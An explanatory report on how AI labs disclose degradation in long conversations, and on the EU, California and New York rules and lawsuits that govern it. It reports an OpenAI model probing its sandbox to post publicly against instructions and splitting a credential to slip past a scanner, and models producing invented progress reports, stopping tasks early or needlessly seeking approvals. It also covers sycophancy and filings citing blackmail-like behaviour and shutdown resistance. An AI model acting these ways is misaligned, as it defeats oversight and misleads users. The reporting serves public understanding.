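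OpenAI also graded the summaries, which averaged 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy over more than 4,000 evaluations. An average of 4.34 could mean many small inaccuracies or a few serious ones. A novelist who researched a poisoning for a plot, and whose summary was wrong, might later get guarded answers about garden chemicals without knowing why. OpenAI checked for side effects in everyday chats and found that users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without the summaries. That is reassuring about the average chat, but a test of everyday chats would include few people like the novelist.

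The model release notes have no entry for safety summaries, so a regular reader of that page would have missed the change. That September, OpenAI included tests with what appears to be the same safeguard in its system card for GPT-6 Astra, but the results were for a newer model.

### What employees found before customers did

In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* described problems with an unreleased model that can work by itself for very long periods. The model had disproved a well-known conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős earlier that year. When a limited group inside the company began using it, the model did things that OpenAI's launch tests had not covered.

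In one case, OpenAI asked the model to work on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and told it to post its results only to Slack. The model instead followed the contest's instructions, which were to submit results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. Its sandbox, a closed environment meant to stop it from reaching outside systems, blocked this, so the model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox. Earlier models had given up when they were blocked.

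In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using an access credential. The model split the credential into two disguised pieces and reassembled them when its program ran, so the whole credential was never visible to the scanner. Each step might have looked acceptable on its own, so OpenAI moved from checking single actions to monitoring the whole sequence.

Not all of this is drift, since longer runs also give a model more chances to fail. The contest entry looks more like an effect of the context, because the model acted on text that came with the task instead of its user's instruction. OpenAI's clearest finding about the effect of interaction history is that its models got worse at remembering instructions over long runs. After OpenAI trained the new model to remember them, the model stayed aligned for longer.

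That finding seems to conflict with Kruthof's experiment, in which models could recite constraints they then broke. But Kruthof's conversations had at most six turns, while these runs could last for hours or days, so forgetting may become a problem only in much longer interactions. OpenAI may also use "remembering" to include acting on an instruction, and its post doesn't describe a test that would distinguish recalling an instruction from following it.

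OpenAI paused access to the model, built new tests from the incidents, and added a monitor that can stop a session and alert the user. It then replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. One of these was a command that would have shut down every process the model had permission to stop, but it timed out. OpenAI published no counts, so readers can't work out what share the monitor caught.

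The post is unusually concrete about what the model did, and safety researchers could use its examples to design tests. It is less useful to customers because OpenAI doesn't name the model or point to a system card for it. Nobody outside the company could tell which later product, if any, had inherited the weakness.

### Instructions for developers

Anthropic publishes many of its observations about long sessions as advice on writing prompts. *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* describes "caution that builds up," in which agents ask for approvals they don't need or hold back routine work. Anthropic's reviewers saw the reverse in some safety conversations with Fable 5.1, where the model relaxed a limit it had already set. The two observations come from different models and kinds of work, but they suggest that long sessions don't always make a model more permissive.

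The guide also warns that Fable 5.2 sometimes ends its turn before finishing a long task, with an offer to continue or a list of what remains. This happens more often when the developer sets the model to put less effort into thinking. Anthropic supplies wording that developers can add to their system prompt to prevent it.

Developers can add such wording only to new conversations. If a developer changes the system prompt and then resumes a stored conversation, the API may reject the request, so Anthropic advises putting new instructions in the latest turn. If the maker of Ana's planning app learns about a problem from the guide, updating the app's prompt will help future customers, but the maker will have to handle Ana's existing chat separately.

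Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, the guide for an earlier model, is even more specific about session length. It says that deep into a long session, the model can announce its next step and then stop without taking it. In very long sessions, the model may suggest starting afresh or cut its own work short, usually when the software shows it a countdown of the space remaining in its context. Anthropic calls both problems rare but gives no rates. The guide also says that after many steps, the model's messages to the user can fill up with shorthand and references to reasoning the user never saw.

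That guide also offers a remedy for invented progress reports. Anthropic found that they almost disappear, even on tasks designed to provoke them, when the developer tells the model to check each claim against the results it has actually received. Publishing the rates with and without that instruction would show how much users should worry when an app lacks it.

Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* tells developers about a problem with compaction, the practice of replacing a long conversation with a summary so that it fits in the context. The summaries can drop constraints, decisions or exact details. A summary might leave out Ana's €40,000 borrowing limit, even if the model would have respected the limit had it stayed in the context. The guide also says that Fable 5.1 gives users fewer updates during long chains of actions, and that its final message sometimes covers only the last step.

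People who use the finished products get a different emphasis. Anthropic's *Working with Claude Fable 5 in Claude Cowork* recommends the model as particularly effective at doing multi-step work on its own for long periods. The developer guide praises the same ability. Occasional early stops don't make that praise wrong, but someone planning to leave the model working overnight would benefit from knowing about them.

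### Finding the right page

The information is scattered even within one company. OpenAI announces model changes on one help page and product changes on another, the *ChatGPT release notes*. It publishes accounts of failures on its blog and some test results in addenda to system cards.

Version labels are a problem mainly in OpenAI's posts. A developer who found OpenAI's August 2025 warning today would have to guess whether it still applied. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, by contrast, links to nine guides, each for one model or a pair of models, and advises developers to retest any technique that names one model before using it with another. If the maker of Ana's app switches from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, it can compare the two guides to see what to check.

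The Fable 5 guide is written for developers, who can paste Anthropic's suggested wording straight into an app. That is more useful to them than another percentage in a system card. But the guide doesn't mention flattery, and although it covers stalled tasks and unreadable summaries in detail, the people most likely to encounter those problems may never learn that Anthropic has described them.

The timing of OpenAI's posts limits their value more than the wording does. OpenAI explained the GPT-4o problem after withdrawing the update, and in May 2026 it described the weaknesses in long conversations along with the improvements. It wrote about its long-running model several weeks after restoring access. Of the four posts, only the one from August 2025 came out while OpenAI was still working on the problem. It was also the only one that gave users a warning they could still act on, by starting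 a new chat.

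## What does the law require labs to disclose?

As of December 2026, neither the EU's AI Act nor California's law on advanced models clearly requires a lab to tell the public that its model gets worse in long chats. The EU rules can require the lab to tell a regulator and the developers who build on the model. The broadest duty to the public comes from consumer protection law, which bans misleading claims about any product.

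A hypothetical case shows how the rules differ. A lab's tests find that its chat model responds well to distressed users in 98% of first replies but only 80% of replies at turn 40. As far as the lab knows, nobody has been hurt. Months later, a user suffers serious harm after a long conversation, and the lab suspects that the model's late replies contributed.

### What the EU requires for every general-purpose model

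The AI Act sets duties for companies that provide general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, these duties have applied since August 2, 2025.

The European Commission's *Article 53*, which gives the text as amended to July 2026, requires a lab to keep technical documentation of its model, including the results of its evaluations. The lab must give this documentation on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and the office must keep it confidential. The only document the article requires the lab to publish is a summary of the content used for training.

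So the 80% result belongs in the lab's files, and the AI Office can see it on request. The Future of Life Institute's *Annex XI* reproduces the list of required contents, which for the most advanced models also includes an explanation of how the lab looks for limitations. A lab that tests only single replies would therefore have to describe a method that can't find this problem.

Developers who build on a lab's model are entitled to more information than the public. The lab must give them enough for "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. The European Commission's *Annex XII* sets the minimum contents, which include the licence, the file formats and the length of the context window, but nothing about how the model behaves as that window fills up.

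Article 53 requires a lab to give developers a good understanding of the model's limitations, so supplying the listed items alone is not enough. A developer who doesn't know that the model handles distress much worse by turn 40 hardly understands its limitations. On this reading, the lab should tell the maker of Ana's planning app about the problem, although it may withhold trade secrets. The Commission or a court could read the article more narrowly. The article does not require the app's maker to pass the warning on to Ana.

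### The safety report for the most advanced models

Additional duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which roughly means risks that come with the most advanced capabilities and could affect large parts of society. The Act presumes a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Labs can show they meet these duties by following a voluntary Code of Practice. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, while Meta refused.

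The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the Code that requires a signatory to write a Model Report for the AI Office before releasing a model. The report must describe, among other things, the model's "propensities", which the Code defines as tendencies to show certain behaviors. Its examples include making things up and performing unreliably. The list isn't exhaustive, and although it doesn't mention drift, a tendency to become less reliable by turn 40 fits the definition.

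However, the Code requires only a high-level description of propensities, so a single sentence without figures might be enough. If the problem bears on a systemic risk, the lab must include all relevant test results, explain how it scored them, compare them across model versions, and supply at least five random samples from each test. With samples of whole conversations, the AI Office could see whether the failures at turn 40 were clumsy or dangerous.

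It is debatable whether poor handling of distressed users is a systemic risk. The Code names public mental health among the risks a lab must consider, and a popular chat app reaches many people in distress. The Code also mentions multi-turn interactions when it describes harmful manipulation, but that description covers the strategic distortion of people's beliefs or behavior, not a model that gradually stops recommending a hotline.

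However, a systemic risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities. In August 2025, OpenAI described safeguards that weakened over long conversations, so a lab could argue that weaker models had the same fault and that the risk therefore doesn't qualify. The experts who chaired the drafting of the chapter want the Commission to confine these duties to risks specific to the frontier. A lab would have a respectable argument for leaving the 80% figure out of its report, but it would still have to describe the propensity.

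The AI Office receives the Model Report without redactions, except those that national security laws require. But a signatory must publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks", and it can remove sensitive commercial information from it. In the invented case, the lab could tell the AI Office about the decline and leave it out of the public summary.

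If a lab deliberately changes a model in a way that materially undermines the model's safety case, the lab must also update the report before releasing the change. A change like the one that made GPT-4o flatter its users might trigger this duty today, but only if the lab recognized the new behavior before launch.

### When someone comes to harm

Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024) summarizes the AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to a death, serious harm to someone's health, or certain other kinds of damage. A weakness found in a test does not meet this definition, so in the first part of the invented case the lab has no serious incident to report.

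If a user suffers serious physical or mental harm, the Code gives the lab 15 days to send the AI Office an initial report, or 10 days if someone has died. The period starts when the lab learns that its model was involved, and a reasonably likely connection is enough.

Later reports must explain the cause, including what the user typed, what the model replied, and which safeguards failed. They must also cover related patterns from monitoring, such as near misses. A lab would find it hard to leave the decline by turn 40 out of these reports. It must send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. MLex (2025) reported in November that the Commission had published a template for these reports.

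Labs send the incident reports to authorities, and this procedure doesn't require them to warn other users who are having similar conversations at the time.

### What the 2026 Digital Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to the AI Act, took effect on July 27, 2026. It left the duties described above almost unchanged, but it contains the EU wording that comes closest to this report's subject. The text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires a company in some cases to inform another about "known limitations and failure modes".

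The clause applies when someone turns an existing AI system into a "high-risk" one, for example by adapting a chat assistant to decide whether applicants are creditworthy. The original provider must then tell the new provider what it knows about how the system fails. That would clearly include a tendency to rate applicants more favorably after a long, friendly chat.

A provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The duty also doesn't apply yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new start dates as December 2, 2027, for uses such as credit scoring, and August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products.

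The Omnibus also put the AI Office in charge of most systems, such as ChatGPT, that a company builds on its own model. One regulator can now examine the model together with its system prompt and memory feature, and can order the company to provide access to the system and explain how it works.

### California's law on catastrophic risk

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, with extra duties for those whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces the law's text.

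These developers must publish a transparency report with each new model, which can be part of a system card. The report must list the model's languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law does not require the report to cover ordinary limitations.

The invented case falls outside the definition of catastrophic risk, which requires a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes over $1 billion in damage. The model must also have helped with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. If late replies contributed to 60 serious injuries in a year, each in a separate conversation, no single incident would meet the injury threshold.

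California's SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. One category is a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, with no minimum number of victims. The law doesn't define "loss of control", so a lawyer might try to apply the term to a chat model whose safety training had stopped working. That reading seems too broad, because the law elsewhere uses "control" to mean stopping a model from evading its developer or user.

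Another category fits some long-running agents better. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The unreleased OpenAI model that disguised a credential to get it past a scanner comes close, though it's debatable whether the episode showed a greater risk of catastrophe. If OpenAI reported it, the public couldn't obtain the report, because the law exempts such reports from public records requests.

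SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements, but only about catastrophic risk or a large developer's compliance with its own safety framework. A lab would not violate this law by falsely claiming that its model responds equally well to distressed users at every turn of a conversation. The law's whistleblower protections cover only certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law, so an employee who leaked the 80% figure would need protection from another law.

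The legislature deliberately kept SB 53 narrow, to track the most serious dangers from the most advanced models without burdening smaller companies. A law that required labs to report every known weakness would be far harder to write and enforce. But the narrow scope means a 300-page system card can satisfy SB 53 without mentioning long conversations.

### New York's law, from January

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) is not yet in force. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), which also describes amendments that brought the act closer to California's law. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* contrasts the act's focus on catastrophic harm with other state laws that address consumer deception.

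New York's RAISE Act differs from California's law mainly in how quickly developers must disclose an incident. Pozza, Scott and White report in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that developers will have 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will be able to write further rules. For now, the invented case would probably fall outside this law too, both before and after the user comes to harm.

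### Laws on companion chatbots

California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, is much more relevant because it covers chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and keep up a relationship over several interactions. A general assistant with a memory feature may fit that description. The law excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, so Ana's planning app would probably be exempt, even if a user whose bakery was failing confided in it.

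A company that offers a companion chatbot must have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which includes referring users at risk to crisis services. It must publish details of the protocol on its website, but this duty doesn't cover the results. The lab in the invented case could therefore describe its protocol accurately without disclosing that the model follows it less reliably by turn 40.

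From July 2027, companies must also report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention. Each report must include the number of times the company referred users to crisis services, and the office will publish data from the reports. That number doesn't measure how often a model missed someone who needed help. It could rise because the model improved or because more people in distress used it.

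SB 243 has one rule that depends on the length of use. At least every three hours, chatbot operators must remind users they know to be minors to take a break, and tell them again that they are talking to a machine. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, New York's new chatbot rules require AI companions to repeat, at least every three hours of continued use, that the user isn't talking to a person. Lawmakers in both states thus accepted that long sessions call for a notice, but like ChatGPT's own break reminders, the required notices leave out reliability.

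### Can Washington override the states?

On December 11, 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). The order does not itself cancel any state law, which would take an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order and signed amendments to the act the following March.

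California and New York have both prepared for federal rules. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and it lets California accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard for incident reports. According to Davis Polk, New York's new office will also be able to approve such alternatives. If Congress replaced both laws, users would lose little information about long conversations, because neither law requires labs to disclose any, but losing SB 243 would matter more.

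### Silence and half-truths

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a national ban on deceptive and unfair business practices that long predates AI. Under the commission's *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983), a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and matters to their decisions. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone.

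How this applies to the lab depends on what it has told people. Suppose its website promises that the assistant "recognizes when you're struggling and points you to help." The promise is true of first replies, but many readers would take it to cover long conversations too. If the lab didn't mention the decline by turn 40, the promise would then be a half-truth, which the FTC can treat as deceptive. A correction on page 200 of a system card probably wouldn't be enough, since the 1983 statement says that fine print may not correct a misleading claim.

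If the lab has made no claim about distressed users, the FTC has a harder case. In 1984, it ruled that International Harvester had acted unfairly, but not deceptively, by failing to warn farmers adequately that hot fuel could spray from its tractors. To prove unfairness, the FTC must show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it.

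A distressed user can't avoid a weakness that only the lab knows about, and a warning would be a small burden. The likelihood of substantial injury is harder to establish, because a score of 80% doesn't show how serious the failures were. A lab that has never graded how severe its model's failures are might not know whether it has a duty to warn.

EU consumer law goes further. Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a company can mislead people simply by omitting material information that an average consumer needs to make an informed decision about buying or using a product. Someone choosing an assistant for emotional support could plausibly need to know about the decline, but someone who wants help with spreadsheets probably wouldn't.

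The FTC has started to ask labs for evidence. In September 2025, it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they test and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children and teenagers. In October 2026, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the FTC had confirmed a separate investigation, begun that summer, into possible violations of consumer protection law. The FTC reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies.

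Later that month, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the FTC had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and people at other AI companies. A subpoena is a demand for evidence and does not mean a company broke the law. Neither report mentions drift, but a request for records of safety incidents could well give the FTC internal results on long conversations that users don't have.

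### The case under each set of rules

The table applies the rules to the invented lab. Private and state lawsuits can create pressure to warn users even where these rules don't.

| Rules | The lab knows of the decline, but of no harm | A user comes to serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, all general-purpose models | Regulator only, on request; developers should probably hear too | Same |
| EU AI Act and Code, most advanced models | Regulator only, unless a public summary is necessary | Regulator only, within 15 days, or 10 after a death |
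| California SB 53 | No duty | Almost certainly no duty |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Probably no duty | Probably no duty |
| California SB 243, if the product is a companion chatbot | Public duty to describe the protocol, but not the decline | Same |
| US ban on deceptive and unfair practices | Public duty if the lab's claims would otherwise mislead; possibly also if silence is unfair | Same, with stronger evidence of injury |
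| EU ban on misleading omissions | Public duty if consumers need the information to decide | Same, with stronger evidence that they need it |

Information that goes first to a regulator can still become public. The AI Office must publish its decisions against companies whose systems break the AI Act, including the companies' names and the main findings. Starting in January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services will publish yearly summaries of critical safety incidents without identifying the companies.

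Outside researchers may inform the public sooner. Signatories to the Code generally have to give independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with the fewest safeguards, and normally can't delay publication of the findings for more than 30 business days after learning of them. If an evaluator found the same decline by turn 40, the public could read about it within about six weeks, even if the lab had told only the AI Office.

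## How does the risk of being sued affect what labs disclose?

Lawsuits give labs reasons both to publish what they know and to withhold it. If a lab reports that its model handles distressed users worse late in a conversation, an injured user's lawyers can quote the report to show that the lab knew, but if the lab says nothing, they can argue that it hid a danger. Parents suing OpenAI over their son's death have quoted a system card and a blog post against the company. OpenAI has kept publishing since then, so the risk of liability has not stopped it from disclosing altogether.

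### What a plaintiff has to prove

Failure to warn is a claim that a maker knew or should have known of a product's danger and didn't tell users. The details vary by state. Many of the cases against OpenAI are in California, where a plaintiff can bring the claim under strict liability, which doesn't require proof of carelessness, or under negligence, which does. The invented lab from the previous section, for example, has a model that responds well to distressed users in 98% of first replies but only 80% of replies at turn 40.

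The plaintiff must first show that the lab knew or could have known about the risk. In strict liability, it is enough that the risk was knowable from the scientific knowledge generally accepted at the time, and in negligence, that the lab reasonably should have known about it. This lab has a test result, so it would struggle to deny that it knew. A lab that never tested late replies would have a better argument, but a court could still decide that any large lab should have looked, because researchers have published experiments on long conversations and OpenAI has warned about them.

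The next requirement is foreseeability. The danger must arise from a use or misuse that the lab could reasonably have expected, and ordinary users must be unlikely to recognize the danger themselves. Any lab can expect people to send forty messages, but it is more debatable whether it should also expect a teenager to break its terms of use.

An adequate warning has to reach the people at risk and tell them what the danger is. Neither a break reminder nor a figure deep in a system card does both. California law sometimes lets a supplier rely on a knowledgeable business customer to pass a warning on. The lab could therefore try to meet its duty by warning the developer of Ana's planning app, but it would need good reason to expect the developer to tell Ana.

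Causation is often the hardest step. Let p₁ be the failure rate for first replies, 2%, and p₄₀ the rate at turn 40, 20%. If the lab measured both on comparable requests, the share of late failures that the conversation history accounts for is

(p₄₀ − p₁) / p₄₀ = (20% − 2%) / 20% = 90%.

That makes it likely that the history caused a particular bad reply at turn 40. The plaintiff must still show that the reply contributed to the injury and that a warning would have changed what happened. Someone in crisis might ignore a notice, while a parent who had seen it months earlier might have acted on it.

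A lab's lawyers might dislike results broken down by turn for this reason. System cards usually give a single rate for whole conversations, which doesn't allow the calculation. Labs may have chosen that format simply because it is shorter, but the risk of being sued also gives them a reason to prefer it.

### Which disclosures can a jury see?

Courts generally let a plaintiff use a company's own statements against it, but Federal Rule of Evidence 407 makes an exception for repairs. If a company takes a measure that would have made an earlier injury less likely, the plaintiff can't use that measure to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning. Otherwise a company might put off fixing a product because the fix could be treated as an admission of fault. The judge can still admit the evidence for other purposes, such as showing that a precaution was feasible if the company denies it.

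The federal rule would probably apply to a lab's actions roughly as follows.

| What the lab does after someone is injured | Can the plaintiff use it to prove a defect or the need for a warning? |
|---|---|
| Changes the system prompt to improve late replies | No |
| Adds a notice about long chats to the app | No |
| Publishes a post explaining that late replies were unreliable | Probably yes, because an explanation isn't itself a repair |
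| Publishes a card with the old model's scores next to the new model's | Probably yes for the old scores, less clearly for the improvement |

The last two answers are the least certain. Several federal courts have allowed juries to see a company's investigation of an accident while excluding the repairs that followed. A lab could argue that its post was a warning and should therefore be excluded as a remedial measure, like the repairs. That argument is stronger for a post that tells users to start a new chat than for one that only describes what went wrong.

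Rule 407 also depends on timing, because it covers only measures taken after an injury. OpenAI published its post about long conversations in August 2025, so the rule could apply if someone was injured that April. It doesn't apply to an injury in 2026, when the post would be ordinary evidence that OpenAI knew about the problem.

California's rule, section 1151 of its Evidence Code, is narrower. It excludes later measures as proof of negligence or other culpable conduct, but in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) the state's supreme court held that it doesn't apply to strict liability. After an accident, the company had switched a gearbox from aluminum to iron. The court thought it unrealistic that a mass producer would leave a product unimproved, and risk many more lawsuits, to keep one plaintiff from using the change as evidence.

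The federal rule therefore protects a quiet fix better than a public explanation. A lab that rewrites its system prompt without telling anyone gets the rule's protection, but if it also publishes the failure rate, a plaintiff may be able to use that figure as evidence.

### How the Raines use OpenAI's own numbers

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI on August 26, 2025, over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, that April. In Edelson PC's *Raine v. OpenAI First Amended Complaint*, they allege that he began using ChatGPT for schoolwork and that over several months and thousands of chats it became his closest confidant. They allege that it validated his despair, discussed methods of suicide with him, and drew him away from his family. They also allege that OpenAI designed GPT-4o's memory, agreeable manner, and tendency to prolong conversations to make users dependent.

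The Raines base part of their case on the GPT-5 system card, which OpenAI published on August 7, 2025. According to the complaint, GPT-4o scored 100% on one category of self-harm test on single prompts, but 73.5% in multi-turn conversations. The Raines infer that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o's safety almost entirely with isolated prompts, although it had built the model for long exchanges. They also quote OpenAI's August 26 post as an admission that it knew its safeguards weakened.

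The 26.5-point gap is serious, but it doesn't support every conclusion the Raines draw from it. They don't show that the two tests used the same requests, so some of the difference could come from harder requests in one test. The card also appeared in August, four months after Adam's death, so its score doesn't establish what OpenAI knew in April. OpenAI's remark in the post that it had learned of the problem "over time" is better evidence of earlier knowledge, though it gives no date.

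The Raines also argue that OpenAI admitted the flaw only after their lawsuit exposed its testing. That is hard to accept because, by their own dates, OpenAI published the 73.5% figure 19 days before they sued. OpenAI could still have concealed the problem before August. But a lab lawyer reading the complaint would notice that the most damaging number came from a table OpenAI chose to publish.

*OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* (Malik) reports that OpenAI's defense relies on claims of misuse and on limits to its liability. The company has also said that ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. That figure is relevant, but it doesn't rule out drift, because the referrals could have become rarer over many months of conversation or appeared beside harmful replies. Both sides would learn more from the share of relevant messages that received a referral each month.

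Other families describe harm that built up over time. Zane Shamblin's parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged him during a four-hour exchange just before his death. According to McGuireWoods (2025), a law firm that summarized their claims, they also allege that it displayed a message about handing him over to a human when no handover took place. eWeek's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After Teen’s Fatal Overdose* describes another case, in which the parents allege that ChatGPT used their son's history of drug use to shape its later answers. They accuse OpenAI of failing to warn, among other claims.

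Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) adds a claim of negligent undertaking, which applies to someone who takes on the task of protecting others and does it carelessly. This claim could also affect disclosure, because a lab that advertises a safeguard for long conversations gives plaintiffs evidence that it took on that task. Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), also from June, keeps to the more usual failure-to-warn claims, one in strict liability and one in negligence.

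### Is a chatbot a product?

Strict product liability applies only to products, and companies have argued that a chatbot is a service or that its answers are speech. *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death and Product Liability Claims Over Teen’s ChatGPT Use*, a law firm's article, calls ChatGPT's status as a product a central issue in the Raine case. If ChatGPT isn't a product, the strict liability claims fail, although a court could still consider ordinary negligence.

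The best-known ruling is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI, a service that lets people chat with invented characters, after her 14-year-old son died. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed. The judge treated the app as a product where the claims concerned defects in its design rather than the ideas expressed in the conversations. At that early stage, the judge also declined to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court ruled on the case.

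The distinction between design and ideas suits claims about tendencies that appear over the course of an interaction. A plaintiff who shows that safeguards weaken after forty turns, whatever the subject, is describing how the product works, while one who objects to a single offensive answer is complaining about content. The distinction is harder to draw when the alleged defect is flattery, because nobody can identify flattery without looking at what the model wrote.

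*Garcia* doesn't bind judges in California, but National Law Review mentions it in connection with a growing number of cases that apply product liability to language models, including those against OpenAI in San Francisco. On February 3, 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy ordered the coordination of the San Francisco cases, including *Raine*, in the Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Coordination lets one judge handle shared questions, so a single ruling on whether ChatGPT is a product could affect many families.

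The deaths of Stein-Erik Soelberg and his mother have led to suits in both state and federal court. Soelberg killed her and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT had fed his delusions for weeks. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that in April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss the federal suit on the ground that the family had also sued in state court. The ruling didn't decide whether ChatGPT is a product. The two courts have different rules on evidence of measures taken after an injury, so one jury might hear about a fix that OpenAI made after the deaths while the other doesn't.

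### The suits of autumn 2026

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI. They used the same outside lawyers, and long passages of the suits are identical. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety, especially to parents. The states also allege that ChatGPT encouraged violence, suicide and delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. They cite the sycophancy of some models as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to keep them engaged.

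In a deception case, a system card can provide the evidence that a company's advertising was a half-truth. The invented lab could avoid that by toning down its advertising, but also by leaving the 80% figure out of the card.

Bernard and Hendrix report that the states have already cited OpenAI's recent admissions in another context, to support claims about agents that act against users' intentions. The admissions concern an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Iowa brings a separate count over OpenAI's testing of such agents. According to Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant*, Arizona challenges the chatbot's design as well as its marketing. OpenAI points to its safeguards and says it continues to strengthen them.

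Florida had sued in June. Texas followed in late October, naming both OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. According to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*, Texas alleges that the chatbot often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children, in breach of consumer protection law.

Private plaintiffs filed five more suits on October 13 and 14. One is a proposed class action over children's data. The advocacy organization Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three of the others, in which the alleged harm developed over months. The family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died by suicide, alleges that philosophical conversations with ChatGPT persuaded him that life was suffering. Mariah Hill and Garrett Works allege that sustained manipulation led to psychosis, from which they are recovering.

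These suits can't show how often such harm occurs, because lawyers choose cases in which something went badly wrong. But after a dozen or more complaints about long conversations, a lab would struggle to persuade a court that the danger was unforeseeable.

### What Anthropic told its investors

Companies that sell shares to the public face a different kind of liability. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue a company if its registration statement, when it took effect, contained a materially false claim or omitted a fact they needed to avoid being misled. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Anthropic published its registration statement, an S-1, on October 26, 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Flags Potential AI Harms and Business Costs* (2026) notes that the statement had not taken effect when the company announced it.

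The threat of such suits encourages companies to mention every risk they can think of. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that Anthropic's risk factors run to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. Jay Ritter, a finance professor quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, points out that companies going public commonly list many risks.

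Anthropic warns investors that AI models, including its own, have behaved in ways that resemble blackmail and have tried to resist being shut down. It also discloses that four of its models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. In one incident, a model used a password it had found to become an administrator, collected more credentials, changed settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic says it found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks.

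Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic also warns that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result." A reader of a future system card would want to know whether a lower failure rate meant better behavior or a less reliable test.

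Anthropic describes the break-ins in detail, but EconoTimes observes that the company's passage about strategic or self-protective behavior names no model, incident or test. The passage covers behavior that models have shown or could show. In 2021, a federal appeals court let investors pursue a claim that Google's parent company had described a security risk as hypothetical after it had found a problem. Anthropic's wording avoids describing the behavior as purely hypothetical, but it gives readers very little information.

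*The LLM Public Offering* (2026), a law journal's blog post, predicted in March that the first such filing would force a frontier lab to give a legally enforceable account of the risks its systems pose. Anthropic's filing partly confirms this. But none of the warnings above would help Ana decide whether to trust the thirtieth reply. A model that praises her bakery too warmly matters to investors only if the company loses customers or has to pay fines or damages as a result. Lawsuits over long conversations could bring the subject into securities filings, because shareholders lose money when the company has to pay for users' injuries.

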